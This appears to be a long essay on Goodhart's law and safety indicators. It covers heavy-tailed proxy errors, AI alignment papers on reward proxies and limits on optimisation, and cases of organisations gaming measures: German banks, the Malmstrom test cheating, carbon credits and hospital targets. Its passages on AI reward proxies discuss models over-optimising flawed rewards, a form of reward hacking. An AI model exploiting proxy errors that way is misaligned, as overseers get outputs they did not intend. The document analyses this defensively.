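A designer needs to know how a plant would raise its score. If the plant can do so without improving the condition that prevents the accident, the correlation between scores and accidents in past data is a poor guide to how much a higher score reduces the risk.

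### Why the largest errors matter most

The regressional example assumed, for convenience, that noise is normally distributed, which means the probability of an error falls extremely fast as its size increases. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability falls slowly, so most errors are small but a few are enormous. Errors in inspection scores could plausibly be heavy-tailed, for example if an inspector occasionally files the record of the wrong plant.

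Noise can have the same average and variance but heavier tails. If it follows a rescaled Student's t with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, it exceeds 5 at about one site in 600, compared with one in 3.5 million when it is normal. The overall correlation between score and safety is still 0.71.

| Score | Expected true safety, normal noise | Expected true safety, heavy-tailed noise |
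|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Up to a score of 3, an inspector could hardly tell which kind of noise was present. Above that, the likely explanation for a score depends heavily on the kind of noise. With normal noise, a score of 6 most likely combines safety of 3 with noise of 3, because noise of 6 is almost impossible. With heavy-tailed noise, an average site with noise of 6 is over six times as likely as a site with safety of 3 and noise of 3. The highest scores therefore come mostly from the largest errors, and a site that scores 10 is expected to be only slightly safer than average.

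In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. They prove results about how the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring candidates changes as selection becomes stricter. They call it weak Goodhart if the correlation falls to about zero, which makes more optimisation useless, and strong Goodhart if it turns negative, which makes more optimisation harmful. When the discrepancy is independent of the goal, the outcome depends on the tails of their distributions. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the correlation fades very slowly. If it follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern, and has a thicker tail than the goal, the correlation can become negative.

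Independent noise can make the correlation negative because power-law errors that pass a threshold exceed it, on average, by an amount proportional to the threshold. Suppose that a score is true quality plus error, that quality lies between 0 and 1, and that only candidates scoring above 10 qualify. The worst candidate needs an error above 10, and the best needs one above 9. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, errors that pass such a threshold exceed it by two-thirds on average. The worst candidates that qualify then score about 16.7 on average and the best score 16.0, so within the selected group a higher score is a sign of lower quality.

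By their rules of thumb, if the measure and goal have an overall correlation of 0.99 and the noise is normal, one could safely select about the top one in 50 billion. With power-law noise at the same correlation, it can be counterproductive to go beyond the top 14 percent. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half, and safely selecting the top 1 percent needs a correlation of 0.99995. These limits are rough and do not hold for every heavy-tailed case. In their own example where the goal also followed a power law, harm appeared only at about the top one in four million.

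*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay on the same model, explains that selecting on a score with independent noise is at least never worse on average than choosing at random. In the worst case, the selection finds only errors, and the chosen site is average.

### When the errors depend on the goal

That floor disappears if dangerous sites have the largest errors, which is quite possible, since a badly run plant may also keep bad records. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but have thicker tails where the goal is worse. Stricter selection then makes the expected value of the goal fall without limit.

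Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependence more systematically. They added a benign category, in which the correlation fades among top scores but the goal keeps rising towards its maximum. They also redefined weak to mean the expected goal stays below its maximum, and strong to mean it falls to its minimum. The example with normal noise is benign in these terms. The heavy-tailed example is strong by the 2024 definition but only weak by the 2025 one, because expected safety falls back to its average, not its minimum.

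Majka and El-Mhamdi found that when the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, dependence between them changes how fast the goal rises, but the outcome is still benign. In their second case, large discrepancies accompany low values of the goal, and strict selection drives the goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, the goal declines faster when the tail is lighter. Raising the cut-off tenfold reduces the expected goal a hundredfold with one tail and a thousandfold with a lighter one. This is a single constructed example, but it shows that a designer cannot judge an indicator by the thickness of the tail alone.

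A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that independent noise is a poor model of how proxies fail. People usually choose a proxy because it works in ordinary conditions, and elsewhere it may be unrelated to the goal or even opposed to it. The criticism is fair, so the results on independent noise describe regressional effects and give little reassurance about extremal ones.

### Whether regressional effects are Goodhart's law at all

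*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to Garrabrant's original blog post on the taxonomy, objects that regressional effects are not what Goodhart meant. If taller people are better at basketball on average, choosing by height will miss the best player, but height is no worse a guide among tall people than it was before, so no regularity has collapsed. The essay also objects that the taxonomy defines some categories statistically and the adversarial one by the presence of agents, which makes it hard to show that the categories are separate and cover everything, though its author has more or less accepted this problem as unavoidable.

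Manheim and Garrabrant concede part of the first objection in a footnote, where they say that their categories do not match what Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas originally discussed, because none of the three defined their terms formally. In reply to the second objection, Manheim said that he and Garrabrant acknowledge in the paper that the adversarial category is less clear than the others. In later work, he argues that failures involving several agents are single-agent failures caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

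The objection to regressional effects holds for normal noise, where each extra point of score still indicates the same improvement, but not for heavy tails. In the example above, the score stops being a good measure above 3 even though no agent has reacted and no regime has changed. For a designer, whether a higher score still means a better site matters much more than what the effect is called.

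### Using an indicator as a minimum standard

Ideally, a designer would stop optimising an indicator just before it starts to mislead. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate this point in advance for general-purpose AI, because that would require knowing the tails of a goal that nobody can write down. They recommend stopping early enough to leave a safety margin. Their claim that strong Goodhart is the plausible default is less secure, because it rests on how many ways a proxy can go wrong and not on measured errors.

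For narrower indicators, designers can measure some of the errors by comparing scores with thorough inspections. Random checks are inefficient. In the heavy-tailed example, an audit of 100 random sites has only about a 15 percent chance of including an error above 5. Auditing the top scorers is much more informative because large positive errors collect there. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that a proxy needs validation under the pressure it will guide, but cautions that not every proxy becomes harmful.

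*Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on AI models for legal reasoning, proposes tracking the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window and treating a drift towards zero as a warning. This method requires ongoing measurements of the true reward. It can also give false alarms, because in the benign case the correlation fades while the true reward is still improving.

An indicator that is accurate in most cases can also mislead when maximised. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. A proxy that agrees on the first three but gives the crash a 1 is 75% accurate, yet anyone who maximises it will choose the crash. With ten switches there are 1,024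 settings, and one error could still be enough, because a maximiser will choose a bad setting if the proxy rates it highest. The result shows that such a proxy can exist but doesn't show that it is likely.

Instead of maximising the score, the designer can set a minimum and treat every site above it alike. For example, a regulator might have 1,000 sites, scored as before, and want to pick one to copy. If the noise is normal, the top scorer has an expected true safety of about 2.3, and a random site among those scoring at least 3 has about 1.8. If the noise is heavy-tailed, the top scorer has only about 0.7 and the random site has 1.3. The minimum standard gives up some safety when the noise is normal, but avoids a larger loss, relative to what is achievable, when the noise is heavy-tailed.

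*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the same point with a rare bad option. An AI system produces each of two ordinary answers 49 percent of the time and a strange one 2 percent of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively, and their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Score and acceptability have a correlation of about 0.88, yet the top-scoring answer is the worst. Average acceptability is 0.74 without selection. Always choosing the top-scoring answer lowers it to 0.4, while accepting all answers that score at least 0.6, in their original proportions, raises it to 0.88.

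AI researchers have studied related limits. Cross and colleagues recommend considering a quantilizer, which selects from the top fraction of actions instead of always taking the best. Marklund and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, optimising some flawed proxy by a limited amount does better than not optimising at all, even where full optimisation would be catastrophic. They call this Goldilocks' Law, but the theorem does not specify the right amount of optimisation.

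The type of limit also matters. AI developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found that this works when errors in the reward have light tails but can leave no real gain when they have heavy ones. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) found that choosing the best of a fixed number of candidates avoids the most severe failure for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, because a limited search can find only limited extremes. A regulator could do the same by comparing a few designs instead of searching thousands for the highest score.

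All these limits have drawbacks. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that constraining an AI system also constrains the value it can produce. Similarly, a minimum standard gives a plant no credit for being much safer than required, and the regulator still has to decide where to set it. A minimum that is too low excludes few dangerous sites, while one that is too high selects the same extreme errors as maximising would.

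Setting a minimum value for an indicator does not help if the indicator has stopped tracking what it is meant to measure. At Three Mile Island, the operators could have met a rule requiring a minimum water level in the pressurizer while the core was losing water. They needed a second indicator that would fail in a different way, and they had one: the pressure was falling, which was inconsistent with a system full of water.

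## Predicting how the people and organisations measured will respond

The operators at Three Mile Island wanted the same thing as the people who wrote their rules, but most organisations that report an indicator also have goals of their own, such as profit, promotion or a year without trouble. An organisation that knows which measure the regulator uses can choose the actions that raise it with the least effort, and these may not be the actions that reduce the risk. This is Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial mechanism, though it does not require anyone to be hostile or dishonest.

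A designer can list the possible responses in advance because there are only a few kinds. Suppose a regulator judges a chemical plant by the share of safety valves the plant tests on time.

| Response | What the plant might do | Effect on the risk of an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Hire another technician and test more valves | Falls |
| Moving effort from unmeasured to measured work | Take technicians off alarm testing and put them on valves | Could fall or rise |
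| Selecting easy cases | Test the accessible valves and take the awkward ones off the list | Little change, or a rise |
| Manufacturing the thing rewarded | Install spare valves that are quick to test | Little change |
| False data | Sign for tests that nobody did | Rises if people trust the figures |

The share of valves tested on time goes up in every row, so that figure alone cannot distinguish between the rows. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the same difficulty in the English health service. An official who sees only that a hospital reported meeting its target cannot tell whether all is well or whether the hospital neglected something unmeasured, met the target in a way that defeated its purpose, or made up the figures.

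Bevan and Hood expect the amount of gaming to depend on motive and opportunity, and sort managers and professionals into four types. "Saints" report their own failures. St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to bad runs in its heart and lung transplant programme and then chose to suspend it. "Honest triers" neither volunteer nor disguise their failures. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the official goals but game the target when they have a reason and a chance. "Rational maniacs" reject the goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing.

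People and organisations can move between these types. A hospital that reports honestly may start gaming its figures if it keeps losing to hospitals that game theirs. Staff who reported truthfully when nothing depended on the number may therefore behave differently once a bonus depends on it.

### When one task takes time from another

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why rewarding useful work can make the overall result worse, even if the measure is accurate and everyone reports honestly. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

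The same thing can happen to safety barriers. Suppose a catastrophe occurs only if two barriers both fail, and they fail independently. Each fails with probability 1 ÷ (1 + hours of upkeep it receives), and the staff have ten hours to divide between the barriers. Managers can measure the condition of the first barrier but not the second.

| Hours on measured barrier | Hours on unmeasured barrier | Measured barrier fails | Catastrophe |
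|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 16.7% | 2.8% |
| 7 | 3 | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 9 | 1 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0 | 9.1% | 9.1% |

If a bonus for the first barrier leads staff to spend all ten hours on it, its failure rate falls from 16.7 to 9.1 percent. But the second barrier now always fails, so the chance of catastrophe more than triples, from 2.8 to 9.1 percent. A manager who looked only at the first barrier's failure rate would conclude that the bonus was working.

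Most of the damage comes from the last few hours moved to the measured barrier, so a mild incentive may do little harm. An incentive that brings in extra effort can help. If staff worked two more hours on the measured barrier and still spent five on the other, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 2.1 percent. But extra work on the measured barrier is a poor substitute for work on the other. Staff who ignored the second barrier would have to spend 35 hours on the first to bring the chance back to 2.8 percent.

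Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out how strong the reward should be. In their model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, and more effort has a personal cost. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured results. If the employer can measure one of two tasks exactly and the other not at all, the best bonus for one more unit of measured effort is:

value of that unit − (value of a unit of unmeasured effort × units of unmeasured effort displaced)

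For example, an extra hour on the measured barrier might be worth 10 and an extra hour on the other 30, and each extra hour on the first might displace half an hour on the second. The formula then gives 10 − 15, or −5. A negative bonus would reward people for spoiling the measured work, so the employer's best choice is to offer no bonus. When the formula gives a positive bonus, the bonus should be smaller if the measurement is noisy, because workers who dislike risk want compensation for pay that depends partly on luck.

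Doing the measured task can also make the other task easier. For example, a technician who goes out to test a valve may notice a corroded pipe beside it. The displaced amount is then negative, and the bonus should be larger than the value of the measured task alone.

Their most striking result is that a fixed wage can be the best contract for a job with a vital task that nobody can measure. This holds if the whole job is worthless without that task and the worker cares only about the total time worked, not how it is divided between tasks. Any bonus would then lead the worker to drop the vital task. The result assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage and divide it as their employer asks. That seems plausible for a maintenance crew whose lives depend on the barriers, but less so for a contractor who never visits the site.

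Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with a strong bonus, and the other tasks to someone on a fixed wage. At the chemical plant, one team would test valves and another would look after alarms, so the alarm team could not earn the valve bonus by neglecting the alarms. A manager who can move people between the teams could still be tempted to shift staff to valve testing, so the plant would have to protect the alarm team's hours.

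The evidence cited for the model is consistent with it but indirect. In the electronics industry, for instance, companies were more likely to employ their own sales staff, instead of using independent agents, when they found it hard to measure each person's sales. This suggests that companies consider measurement problems when they design jobs, but it does not show how much harm a badly chosen bonus does.

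### German banks that estimated their own risk

A change in German banking rules gave researchers an unusually clear view of how a number changes when those who produce it benefit from a low value. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Before 2007, the rules sorted loans into a few broad classes, and every loan in a class needed the same share of capital. Basel II, which Germany introduced that year, let banks use their own models instead. A bank estimated each borrower's probability of default within the next year, and a lower estimate reduced the capital it needed.

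*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) covers 1,603 German banks. Only 45 large ones adopted the new approach, but they accounted for about half the loans. Each of these 45 moved its loans over one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the model for that portfolio. For several years, a bank's estimates therefore determined the capital requirement for some of its loans but not others, and it reported estimates for both.

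This allowed the researchers to compare banks that were lending to the same firm in the same year. One bank's loan might already be under the new rules while another's was still waiting for approval, but both banks were estimating the chance that the same firm would default. The estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower where they determined the capital requirement. For a typical borrower, that reduced the required capital by roughly 12.5 to 17.5 percent. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for each bank's circumstances in each year, so it was not simply due to more optimistic banks adopting the models sooner.

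The estimates were also too low in absolute terms. By the researchers' rough calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the required capital for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent. The same banks did not underestimate risk in this way for loans still under the old rules.

Interest rates suggest that the banks knew their risk estimates were too low. On average, they charged more for loans under the new rules, although they reported less risk. For the same firm, they charged about the same or more. Interest rates also seemed to predict defaults better than the reported probabilities did. The loan register did not include interest rates, so Behn and colleagues inferred them from repayments and firms' accounts, which left a much smaller sample. But the pattern of the errors also supports this reading, because banks underestimated risk most where they gained most from doing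 so: when they were short of capital, when loans made up much of their business, and when a firm looked so safe that a small cut in its estimate saved a lot of capital.

How the estimates became too low is less clear. Banks do not seem to have marked down the risk of existing borrowers, since their estimates did not change significantly when those borrowers were moved to the new rules. But estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues say their paper is not about outright fraud, and they compare the result to Goodhart's law. They suggest that banks may have had less reason to include unfavourable impressions of a borrower that supervisors could not check.

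Supervisors examined every model before approving it, and banks had to show that they had used it internally for at least three years. That record was limited evidence of how the model would perform after approval, because low risk estimates had not yet reduced the capital banks had to hold. Banks that adopted the models also increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to other banks. Regulators later limited how far banks could use their own models to reduce their capital requirements.

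### Launch officers who needed perfect scores

Officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, who operate 150 nuclear missiles, used to take three written tests a month. Each had about 30 questions and a pass mark of 90 percent, but commanders wanted 100 percent. The Secretary of the Air Force said in the *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) that test scores were in some cases the only difference between officers who were promoted and those who were not.

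In January 2014, investigators looking into drug use found test answers on officers' phones. The cheating had gone on from November 2011 to November 2013. *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (Burns, 2014) reports that four officers, whom investigators called "the librarians", did much of the sharing. One text message included a photograph of a classified answer.

Published counts of the officers involved range from 34 to 100 because the investigation grew and the counts cover different groups. The US Air Force first announced 34 officers in mid-January, then 92 later that month, and 100 by 27 March. Investigators cleared nine of the 100, which leaves the 91 given in some news reports. A separate investigative office kept nine more cases, mostly about classified information, which leaves 82 officers who faced discipline from their commanders. The often-quoted figure of 79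 comes from a report that covered only 88 cases, nine of them cleared. Three more cases reached the commanders after that.

All these totals include officers who knew about the cheating and did not report it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014) reported roughly 190 launch officers at the base, so more than two in five were involved.

Lowther (2015), a member of the investigation team, wrote in *A year later* that none of the accused officers cheated in order to pass. The Air Force retested almost everyone else in the missile force, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reported that 95.6 percent of 472 officers passed, in line with earlier results. This is reassuring about the force in general, but it is not direct evidence about the accused officers, whom the Air Force had suspended and did not retest.

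The Air Force turned a minimum standard into a score to maximise. Once almost everyone needed 100 percent, scores no longer helped commanders find the officers who needed more training, and officers had a reason to hide their weaknesses. According to a passage of the investigation report quoted by the Observer-Reporter, leaders demanded high scores "while tacitly condoning" help for crew members who might fall short. Lowther also blames wider problems, including staff shortages, old equipment and a feeling among officers that their mission no longer mattered.

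It is uncertain whether the cheating was confined to Malmstrom. The general in charge said he had found no evidence of it elsewhere, but investigators at the other bases questioned people without searching their phones. Jacobson (2014), in *ICBM Force Leaders Removed from Command in Cheating Scandal*, noted earlier reports that cheating had been widespread in the missile force for decades. Removing four unusual officers might have solved the problem if they had caused it, but if the promotion system was the cause, other officers would probably have taken their place.

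The Air Force first stopped recording scores and kept only pass or fail, leaving the pass mark at 90 percent. It then replaced the monthly tests with an extra monthly session in a launch-centre simulator, where crews could make mistakes without losing their qualification. It also planned a less frequent formal evaluation combining written tests, a simulator exercise and observation on duty. When Lowther returned a year later and interviewed more than 50 people, he found dramatic changes under way. But he had helped investigate the problem, and his interviews cannot show whether crews had become better at their jobs.

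### Factories that made waste gas to destroy it

Economists use the term "cobra effect" for a reward that increases the problem it was meant to reduce. The name comes from a story about colonial Delhi, where British officials supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras. Residents bred cobras to collect the money and released them when the payments stopped. The story is poorly documented and may not be true. A United Nations carbon market is a much better documented example.

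Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23. The Kyoto Protocol counted one tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Clean Development Mechanism gave factories in developing countries a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent, that they kept out of the air. Companies in richer countries could buy these credits instead of cutting their own emissions. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* put the cost of destroying the gas at under €1 per credit, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008.

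Researchers had predicted the problem four years earlier. In October 2004, Schneider, Graichen and Stricker (2004), in *Submission to the CDM Executive Board on HFC-23 CDM projects*, calculated what the credits would do to a factory's costs. They assumed that each kilogram of refrigerant produced 0.04 kilograms of waste gas. The profit from the credits, per kilogram of refrigerant, is then:

(price of a credit − cost of destruction) × 11.7 × 0.04

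With credits at $5 and destruction at $0.50, this comes to about $2.11. Making the refrigerant cost about $1.70, so the factory would make a profit even if it threw the refrigerant away. Building a factory just to destroy its waste would already be profitable at a credit price of about $4.

The scheme's rules came to include several safeguards. New factories could not earn credits. Existing factories could claim credits only up to a limit based on their past refrigerant production, and only up to a cut-off ratio of waste gas to refrigerant. The cut-off was 3 percent or the factory's lowest ratio in a past period, whichever was lower.

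Factories adapted to these limits. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) examined data from 19 registered projects, 17 of which had received credits. Most factories kept their waste ratio at the cut-off or just above it, although their ratios had varied much more before the scheme. One factory made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its yearly limit, then cut back or shut down, and started again on the first day of the next crediting year.

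The clearest evidence comes from periods when factories could not earn credits because they had reached the limit. Carbon Market Watch found two such factories. Both produced waste at much lower rates during those periods, in one case only 1.1 percent. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) also found significantly less waste gas when factories could earn nothing from it. Two factories are a small sample, but it is hard to think of a technical reason why waste would fall just when the credits ran out.

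It is less clear that the scheme increased total emissions. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) compared the credits that 12 projects in China and Mexico received with estimates of what they would have emitted otherwise. It found that some credits did not correspond to real reductions, but that the cautious limits also left some real reductions without credits, which roughly made up for the gaming. This result depends on assumptions about what the factories would have done without the scheme, which nobody could observe.

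Weaker safeguards had worse results in Russia, which took part in a similar scheme with less international oversight. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) describes four factories that made more waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it. At one, the production rate of a different gas, sulphur hexafluoride, rose from a historical 2 percent to 16.9 percent. Three of the factories had operated under safeguards that Russia later removed, and the fourth never had them.

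Schneider and colleagues had also proposed that an international fund pay directly for destroying the waste gas. This would have cost less than a dollar per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent and given factories no reason to make more of the gas. But they expected factories to join more slowly without the prospect of large profits.

### Hospital targets that worked

Targets can also produce large real gains. From 2001, the British government gave each English health-care organisation a yearly rating of up to three stars, based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers with poor results risked public embarrassment and dismissal. Bevan and Hood call this system "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet economic planning, in which they identify three common kinds of gaming.

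The first response is the ratchet effect. Planners based next year's target on this year's output, so a prudent factory director would exceed the plan by 5 percent but never by 25. The second, the threshold effect, occurs when everyone has the same target and those already exceeding it let their performance slip towards it. The third is neglect of whatever the target leaves out, such as quality. A designer cannot easily avoid both the ratchet and threshold effects, because basing targets on each organisation's past results strengthens the ratchet effect and setting a common target strengthens the threshold effect.

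Similar problems appeared in England, where one target required family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told the prime minister, Tony Blair, that many practices had responded by refusing to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. This let them meet the target but made it harder for patients to plan a visit for the following week.

Another target required hospitals to treat emergency patients within four hours. *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (Kelman and Friedman, 2009) examined data from all 155 English hospital trusts and found that waiting times fell sharply between 2003 and 2006. It also looked for two side effects that critics had predicted, neglect of other work and manipulation of the figures, and found no evidence of either.

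These findings are compatible. Bevan and Hood explain how a system of targets can go wrong and give examples, while Kelman and Friedman test one target across the whole country. Their study is good evidence that gaming is not inevitable, although it could detect only side effects that left some trace in the data. The four-hour target was probably closer to its goal than most catastrophe indicators are, because a long wait in an emergency department is itself something patients want to avoid. Hospitals also see enough patients for researchers to check quickly whether other results are getting worse, which nobody can do for rare disasters.

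The four-hour threshold itself could still cause problems, because a patient who has already waited longer than that no longer affects the figure. A later proposal was to replace it with an average waiting time. The King's Fund, a health-policy charity, showed that an average could hide other problems by inventing four dysfunctional departments with very different patterns of waiting but the same average wait of 173 minutes.

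### How to run a pre-gaming exercise

In a pre-gaming exercise, people try to game an indicator before anyone depends on it. Schneider and colleagues did this for the carbon market with little more than arithmetic. Before the exercise starts, the designer writes the rule in its final form, including the exact definition, the reward, the cut-off and who reports the data. If the rule is vague, the players have nothing specific to exploit, and the exercise will miss the loopholes that appear later.

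The players should know the work well. Retired plant managers and maintenance planners make better players than the designers, who tend to see only the behaviour they intended. The designers ask the players to get the best score with as little money and effort as possible, first within the rules and then by breaking them, and to consider each of the five responses in turn.

Suppose a plant has 200 safety valves, has tested 180 on time, and will earn a bonus if it reaches 95 percent. The players might find these options:

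- Pay for ten more tests.
- Do the ten tests with technicians taken from alarm maintenance.
- Declare 11 overdue valves out of service, which makes the score 180 out of 189, or 95.2 percent.
- Install 200 new valves and test them all.
- Sign for ten tests that nobody did.

The players then estimate what each option costs and how likely the plant is to get caught. Installing 200 valves is far too expensive, so the designer can ignore that option. Declaring valves out of service takes only some paperwork and may not break any rule, so the designer should expect plants to do it, probably with the valves that are hardest to reach.

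For each easy option, the designer writes down the signs it would leave in the data. Scores might cluster just above the cut-off, as the factories' waste ratios did. Behaviour might change when the reward stops. The reported number might differ from one the organisation uses for its own decisions, as the German banks' default estimates did not match their interest rates. At the plant, the signs would be a sudden rise in valves out of service or in overdue alarm tests. To recognise such changes, the designer needs data from before people at the plant hear about the bonus. Introducing the indicator at some sites before others also provides a comparison, which is how Behn and colleagues measured the banks' response. Audits can then concentrate on the options that leave the fewest signs.

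Next, the designer changes the rule and the players try again. The new rule might fix the list of valves in advance and count any valve out of service as untested unless an inspector agrees to remove it from the list. It might also require the plant to report overdue alarm tests. Several rounds are usually necessary because each change can create a new loophole, as the yearly production limit did for the refrigerant factories. The designer can stop when the easiest way to raise the score also reduces the risk. If no version of the rule achieves that, it may be better to collect the number without rewarding anyone for it, for the same reason that Holmstrom and Milgrom sometimes recommend a fixed wage.

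A pre-gaming exercise is better at finding deliberate tricks than gradual changes in judgement. Players would quickly see that a bank could save capital by lowering its estimates. They would find it harder to predict that estimates for existing borrowers would stay about the same while those for new loans became too optimistic. Players also have only a few days and nothing at stake, whereas a real organisation may have years to study the rule and a lot of money to gain.

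## Checking what happens when everyone acts on the same indicator

A pre-gaming exercise predicts how one organisation will respond to an indicator. An indicator can pass the exercise and still cause trouble, because a response that is honest and sensible for one organisation can be dangerous when all of them make it at once. Something similar happened on London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that opened on 10 June 2000 after extensive tests. When the bridge swayed slightly, people shifted their weight to keep their balance, which pushed it further the same way, and soon the crowd was moving in step. The bridge wobbled violently and was then closed for 18 months. The economist Jon Danielsson (2025) uses the bridge in *Endogenous Risk* to explain how financial markets produce much of their own risk.

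### Value-at-Risk and forced selling

Banks often limit their traders' risk with Value-at-Risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 1 day in 100. In 1996, international bank regulators also made it the basis of their rules on trading risk. If daily returns are normally distributed, Value-at-Risk is about:

2.33 × daily volatility × value of the portfolio

Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, a measure of how much prices usually move. If a bank's limit is 4.66 and daily volatility is 2 percent, the bank can hold a portfolio of 100. If volatility rises to 3 percent, it can hold only about 67 and must sell a third of the portfolio. One bank could probably do this without much effect on prices. But if all banks have the same limit, they must all sell at once, with few buyers left. Prices drop sharply, which raises volatility again. At 4 percent, each bank can hold only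 50 and must sell more.

Losses can force sales too. Danielsson imagines a bank that owns 100 shares worth $10 each, bought with $200 of its own capital and $800 of borrowed money. Its assets may not exceed five times its capital. If the price falls to $9, its capital halves to $100 and its assets are nine times its capital, so it has to sell $400 worth of shares. Those sales lower the price further, which forces more sales, until the bank has 43 shares worth about $8.49 each. It would have kept about 56 shares if its sales had not affected the price. The sales turn a 10 percent fall in the price into a 15 percent fall.

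### Risk as a fixed point

Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2011) claim in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* that equilibrium risk is a fixed point of the mapping from perceived risk to actual risk. Banks trade on their beliefs about volatility, and their trading affects how volatile prices are. At a fixed point, the volatility banks expect equals the volatility that results, so no bank has a reason to change its belief.

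For a simple version, suppose actual volatility, in percent, is 1 plus half of what banks perceive. The fixed point is 2, because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Bad news then raises the first part from 1 to 1.5. Volatility goes up to 2.5, banks notice and sell, and it rises to 2.75, then 2.875, and finally settles at 3. A bank with the limit above can now hold 67, whereas it could have held 80 if volatility had stopped at 2.5. The final rise is:

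initial rise ÷ (1 − response)

The response is the extra volatility that banks create for each extra point of volatility they perceive. With a response of 0.5, the initial half-point rise grows to 1 point. At 0.9 it grows to 5 points, and at 1 or more, volatility keeps rising until banks have nothing left to sell.

In the full model, the response depends on how much capital banks have. Banks with plenty of capital can buy when others sell, which keeps volatility below the level that news alone would cause. As losses use up their capital, they are forced to sell, and volatility rises steeply. The banks in this model are indifferent to risk and their beliefs about volatility are correct, so the feedback comes entirely from the limit, and better forecasts would not remove it. The model explains how the feedback works, but its numbers are illustrative, not estimated from data, so it does not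 show how large the feedback is in real markets.

The model also predicts that the prices of unrelated assets will fall together in a crisis, because the same banks are selling all of them. *The Emperor has no Clothes* (Danielsson, 2001) cites figures that fit this prediction. The correlation between American and German shares was 8.6 percent in months when both markets rose and 52 percent in months when both fell. But bad news that affected both countries could produce the same pattern.

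### Danielsson's corollary and the trouble with one quantile

In the same paper, Danielsson adds a corollary to Goodhart's law: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes." He explains that risk managers treat the market like the weather, which forecasts don't affect, although traders who act on a risk forecast change the risk. Taken literally, the corollary is too strong, because the danger depends on how much of the market acts on the same signal. A model could keep working under regulation if only a few small banks used it, and a popular strategy can fail without any regulation, as Danielsson accepts happened in 1987.

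Value-at-Risk has another weakness that a single bank can exploit. German banks reported less risk by underestimating it, but a bank can lower its Value-at-Risk even if its estimates are accurate. The measure depends only on the point that separates the worst 1 percent of days from the rest, and ignores how bad those days are. Suppose a bank has a Value-at-Risk of 10 and wants to report 5. It can buy options that cover its losses between 5 and 10, and pay for them by accepting larger losses beyond 10. Its Value-at-Risk falls to about 5, but its losses on the worst days grow. Danielsson points out that the bank would be within its rights to do this, though it would also expect less profit.

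The same flaw can make a risky portfolio look safe without any trick. Danielsson gives an example with 100 bonds of $100 each. Each bond has a 1 percent chance of losing its whole value and otherwise earns $2. Risk is measured as the loss a bank should exceed only 1 time in 20. A bank that buys one of each bond has a measured risk of $106, its net loss if three bonds default. A bank that puts all $10,000 into one bond has a 99 percent chance of gaining $200, so its measured risk is negative, even though it has a 1 percent chance of losing everything.

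A possible replacement is expected shortfall, the average loss on the days when losses exceed Value-at-Risk. It would detect both problems, but regulators need much more data to check whether a bank's estimate is right. Regulators can't learn much from either measure about a bank's chance of failing if the threshold is a loss that banks expect two or three times a year.

### How well 1987 and 1998 support the theory

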